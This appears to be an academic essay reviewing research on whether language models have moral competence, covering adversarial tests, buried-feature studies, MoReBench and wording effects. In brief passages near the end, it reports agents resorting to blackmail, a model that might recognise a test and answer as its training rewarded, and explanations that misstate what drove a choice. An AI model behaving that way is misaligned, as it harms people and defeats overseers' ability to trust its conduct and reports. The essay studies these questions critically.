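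Researchers have tested how well models identify morally relevant features and handle moral concepts, but they have much less evidence about whether anything in a model resembles caring.

### Performance and competence

In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* on how to test models for moral competence. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the team, explained their main distinction to his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). A model shows *moral performance* if it gives morally appropriate answers. It has *moral competence* only if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. Kant's grocer shows moral performance but not moral competence. Competence is close to what the features view requires of Owen, except that it doesn't explicitly require caring.

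The distinction matters because of what Haas and her colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises the problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Models have learned from an enormous amount of human moral argument, including the questions psychologists use to test people and published discussions of the answers. A good reply to a familiar question may therefore do little more than repeat someone else's answer.

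Haas and her colleagues propose *adversarial* tests, which use new questions designed so that guessing what people want to hear gives the wrong answer. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. We can illustrate the idea more simply with the pond. Suppose we tell a model that the girl under the water is a diver training for a competition, that her coach is timing her from the bank, and that she is safe. Then we ask whether Owen should pull her out. A model that relies on the case's resemblance to the drowning children in philosophy books will answer yes.

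They also want researchers to ask the same question in different words and formats. In one earlier experiment, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Finally, they want researchers to vary both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details of a case. For example, lying to one's wife is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps her surprise party secret, while it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

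If a model passed enough such tests, we would eventually stop calling its answers imitation. The tests therefore provide evidence about whether a model is aware of relevant features, and about whether it has moral concepts, to the extent that it needs them to answer correctly. They don't provide direct evidence about caring, because a model could track every relevant detail of a story without those details influencing what it does outside the test. May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, but his complaint about existing research is that nobody has adequate tests for competence, which is a reason to withhold judgement.

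### Ready-made and buried features

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared models with people by giving each participant short stories and asking which features were morally relevant, how important each was, why it mattered, what the overall moral judgement should be, and what further information would help.

The first experiment used twelve stories from published research. Such stories usually come with the relevant features already highlighted. Six models answered: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Twenty-two people without philosophical training also answered, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each story. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and said which was better in each of the five respects.

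For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite unpublished stories that no model could have seen, to remove morally loaded language and hide the relevant features among irrelevant details. An expert in moral philosophy chose the best twelve results. This time professional philosophers also answered, and 586 people acted as judges.

The scores below show how well each model identified the relevant features. A score of zero matches the untrained people's level, and a positive score means judges tended to prefer the model's answer.

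| Model | Ready-made features | Buried features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |

On the ready-made stories, no model did significantly worse than the untrained people in any of the five respects. When the features were buried, three models did worse at identifying them, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at judging their importance. The models still did about as well as people at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a conclusion. Gemini was better than people at noticing what information was missing.

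The differences are not enormous, though Kilov and colleagues call the reversal striking. On their logarithmic scale, GPT-4o's score of +0.33 means that a judge would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time, and Claude's score of −0.35 means that a judge would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time. The researchers also hand-picked the human answers, which makes it harder to say that the models are worse than ordinary people. But they did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second.

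The philosophers did no better than the untrained people in any respect. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday moral problems, but the judges were also untrained and may not have recognised a better analysis. The second set of stories was new to the models, and its moral content was also harder to pick out, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Either way, the ready-made stories seem to have made the models look better than they are.

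This is evidence only about whether models notice morally relevant features when someone asks for them. Nobody had told Owen to list what was morally relevant at the pond. A model might do well on the buried stories and still overlook Mr Hale's missing consent while arranging the medication schedule. The six models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The main result is unchanged in the version Kilov and colleagues published in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, but we can't assume that newer models would do equally badly.

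Few researchers have tested whether language models notice morally relevant details without prompting. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' moral abilities between 2020 and 2025. In nearly all of them, whoever prepared the cases had already selected the relevant details. By their count, only one paper had models find those details in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether models could tell that they needed to know more.

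Kilov and colleagues also object to how most researchers score the answers. In 52 of the papers, researchers tested whether a model's judgements matched a reference standard, such as the opinions of a crowd or a panel of experts. Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to match. A model can also match people's answers without reasoning well. Kilov and colleagues compare this to predicting how people will answer mathematics questions. A system that did this perfectly would reproduce all the common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Psychopaths raised a similar problem, since someone can know what other people call wrong without accepting it.

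### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of correct answers by grading how models reason. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show affection. In others, an AI system has to act by itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote weighted criteria for good reasoning, at least twenty for each dilemma, and another language model checked which criteria each response met. The main results concern *thinking traces*, the working that a model produces before its final answer, although only summaries were available for some commercial models.

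The fourteen models included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. On average they satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53 per cent of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48 per cent of those about weighing them. (The paper's running text gives lower averages for harm and weighing, but they don't match the scores it lists for individual models.) In one case, chess coaches worry that an AI tutor is making their students dependent. In its reasoning, a small version of GPT-5 connected this with the students' chances in the coming tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't.

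MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the group behind the buried-features study, concludes from these scores that models have learned to produce inoffensive answers without the reasoning that would support them, which would be a clear case of performance without competence. However, reasoning that never reaches a recommendation also avoids recommending harm, so the high score for harmlessness may partly reflect caution or vagueness. Low scores may also be normal on this test. When Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write good analyses of thirty cases, these averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

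Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underrates the models. Lazar also worked on the buried-features study, so he accepts that models have weaknesses. Zhu and Lazar point out that the human experts had written lists of criteria while the models had written essays, and that nobody puts every relevant consideration into an essay. So they asked models to write lists for 100 of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89 per cent of what the experts had listed, GPT-5.4's 88 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84 per cent. The same models' open-ended answers had scored only about 70 per cent against the experts' criteria.

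They also found that many of the experts' criteria were too specific, although the instructions had asked for criteria that most good responses would meet. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria, which made up 44 per cent of the total, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the rewrites. The average score across thirteen models then rose from 71 to 89.

More general criteria are easier to satisfy, so the higher score doesn't by itself show that the models reason well. It does show that a good part of the original shortfall depended on the experts' phrasing. Another reason for caution about the new scores is that Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, wrote lists that covered 86 per cent of the experts' considerations, nearly as many as the best models. Listing considerations therefore probably requires little more than familiarity with how people discuss moral problems.

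Zhu and Lazar also report that models raised more than twice as many considerations that the experts missed as experts raised that the models missed. Well over half of the models' extra considerations, though, concerned how to frame an answer or admit uncertainty. On consequences, harms and benefits, each side raised about 900 that the other missed. A long list also doesn't show which items matter most. Owen needs to see that the girl is drowning, and seeing thirty other things that might be relevant wouldn't help him.

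A smaller experiment supports the suspicion that a test's format can lower scores. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave models passages about moral theories and asked them to recover an argument's premises or conclusion. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect. They often lost marks for listing several possible conclusions when the researchers wanted one. In follow-up tests with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the instructions that suited it best. Nobody has tried the test on people, so we don't know whether these scores are good.

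When Kierans and colleagues removed the passage and left only the premises, most models recovered the conclusion about as well as before, and some did better, so they had evidently learned these arguments already. The facsimile problem applies here too, since a student who can recite the objections to hedonism may not be able to think of one herself.

These experiments mainly provide evidence about whether models have moral concepts. Models can relate rights, duties and harms to particular cases, explain why a consideration counts for or against an act, and follow the main lines of several moral theories. Current models use moral words far more capably than a child who has only learned a few rules. Philosophers who think that grasping "wrong" requires moral emotions won't be persuaded, however many considerations a model can list. But anyone who attributes concepts to people because of how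 they use words needs a further reason to deny them to models.

### When the wording changes the verdict

A model whose answers depend on morally relevant features should give the same answers when only irrelevant details change, but models often don't. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options in a dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't hold, because the earlier researchers had partly measured the effect of how they presented the options.

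Two later studies that Zhu and Lazar cite suggest the same conclusion. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases when they make moral decisions. In 2026 Shaw and colleagues found that adding irrelevant emotional details to a case could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even where the right answer was fairly clear. The size of these effects counts against the models, rather than their existence, because people have such biases too and we don't conclude that people are unaware of what matters morally.

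Libert and colleagues measured this in models that act rather than just give opinions. In one simulation, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that will stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, it must decide whether to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of the cost. In the third, someone signing up for a financial service asks what happens to his data, and the model may either tell him or send him a link to the privacy policy.

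Each situation appeared in five wordings that kept every relevant fact the same. The stakes also rose in five steps, from a leak that might be safely contained to one that might poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. Some versions removed the dilemma, for example by having the manager give permission. Each of nine leading models went through 10,500 runs.

Libert and colleagues test whether a model's choices make sense together, without saying which choice is correct in the real dilemmas. A model may enter the code only once the leak is bad enough, but it shouldn't enter it for a small leak, refuse for a larger one and enter it again for one larger still. Its choices shouldn't seem random. When everybody affected wants the same thing and the person in charge permits it, the model should do it. It should also make the same choice whichever of the five wordings it gets.

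No model did all this in all three situations, and success in one didn't predict success in another. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points.

The researchers conclude that models like these aren't yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. This goes further than the evidence. They chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible, and a small influence can decide the choice when the reasons are nearly balanced. People might also be swayed by how such a question is worded, but the researchers didn't test people for comparison. The 99-point figure is the largest they found, so it doesn't represent how models usually behave.

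Even so, wording shouldn't have that much influence. Suppose Owen always went into the water when someone shouted "she's drowning" and never when they shouted "that girl has gone under". We would doubt that the girl's danger moved him. By Arpaly's standards, a concern that disappears when the wording changes is very shallow. The result therefore bears on caring, but it may also bear on awareness. A model that ignores the leak under one wording may have failed to register how bad it is, or it may have registered this and done nothing. We can't tell which from its choice alone.

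### Whether moral features move a model

Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to grasp moral concepts and reasons from the ability to shape one's conduct accordingly. They say that language models are much better at the first than the second, and that a model's performance on the first doesn't predict its performance on the second. If that is right, language models have the grasp of moral concepts and reasons that Fern lacks, but may be missing what makes Fern's conduct good.

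MINT Lab describes a 2024 study that suggested a gap between models' general principles and their judgements of particular acts. Nunes and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 which general values mattered and how wrong particular acts were. In people, answers to the first kind of question explained 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in answers to the second, compared with 1 to 10 per cent in the models. Both models are now very out of date, and even the human figures are modest. But a model that endorses fairness in general and ignores it in particular cases seems to have the concept without being guided by it.

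We also can't rely on models' explanations to learn what guides their choices. According to MINT Lab's summary, Samway and colleagues (2025) gave more than fifty models 640 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies in an accident. The models' reasoning before a choice appealed more to duties, while their explanations afterwards appealed more to consequences. At least some of the explanations probably don't report the considerations that produced the choice. People's explanations can fail in the same way, as Huck's excuses for himself suggest, but we have other evidence about people, such as what they are willing to give up for someone.

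For a model, that other evidence has to come from its behavior. In a 2025 study mentioned by Libert and colleagues, Lynch and colleagues tested whether AI agents would resort to blackmail. Calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name affected its readiness to blackmail more than removing the conflict between its goals did. The harm to the victim is the same whatever the agent is called, so if that harm were the agent's main reason for restraint, its name should hardly matter.

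Engineers can use a language model's moral judgements to steer an agent's behaviour. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues did this in simulated environments, and according to MINT Lab it reduced immoral behaviour by 39 per cent without making the agents worse at their tasks. This doesn't show that the agents cared about what makes acts right, because the steering came from outside them.

On the other side, Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay by a moral and political philosopher, points out that models decide every day, for millions of users, which requests to answer and which to refuse. The essay treats their success at this as evidence of a remarkable capacity for a certain kind of normative reasoning. Real requests don't come with their moral features highlighted, so this success is better evidence than most experiments provide that models notice those features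 unaided. But it doesn't show why a model acts on what it notices. A model may refuse to help drug Mr Hale because he hasn't consented, or because people disapproved of such help during training.

One could try to separate these explanations, as we separated the girl's danger from her cry, by telling the model that everyone in this nursing home, including the inspectors, approves of secret sedation, and that Mr Hale has said no. If the model still refuses, its refusal doesn't depend on local approval. If it helps, its earlier refusal probably wasn't about Mr Hale. But a clever model might recognise the test and give the answer its training rewarded.

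Looking inside the model could avoid this problem. Researchers would need to find an internal state that varies with whether Mr Hale has consented, however the story is worded, and then suppress it. If the model then went ahead with the sedative, and suppressing other states had no such effect, his refusal would have been part of why the model had withheld it. A state that played the same role in cases of theft, cruelty and broken promises would be closer to a general representation of wrongness, which might make the model more like Vera than Fern.

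*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models as people, denies that current models are morally competent in the strong sense that requires motivation and concern for others. The failures described here count against stable concern, but they don't show that a language model couldn't have it. A model that passed every test wouldn't settle the matter either. If caring is a lasting disposition to notice people's needs and act on them, such a model would care about Mr Hale, but Véliz would say that it didn't unless it could feel something.
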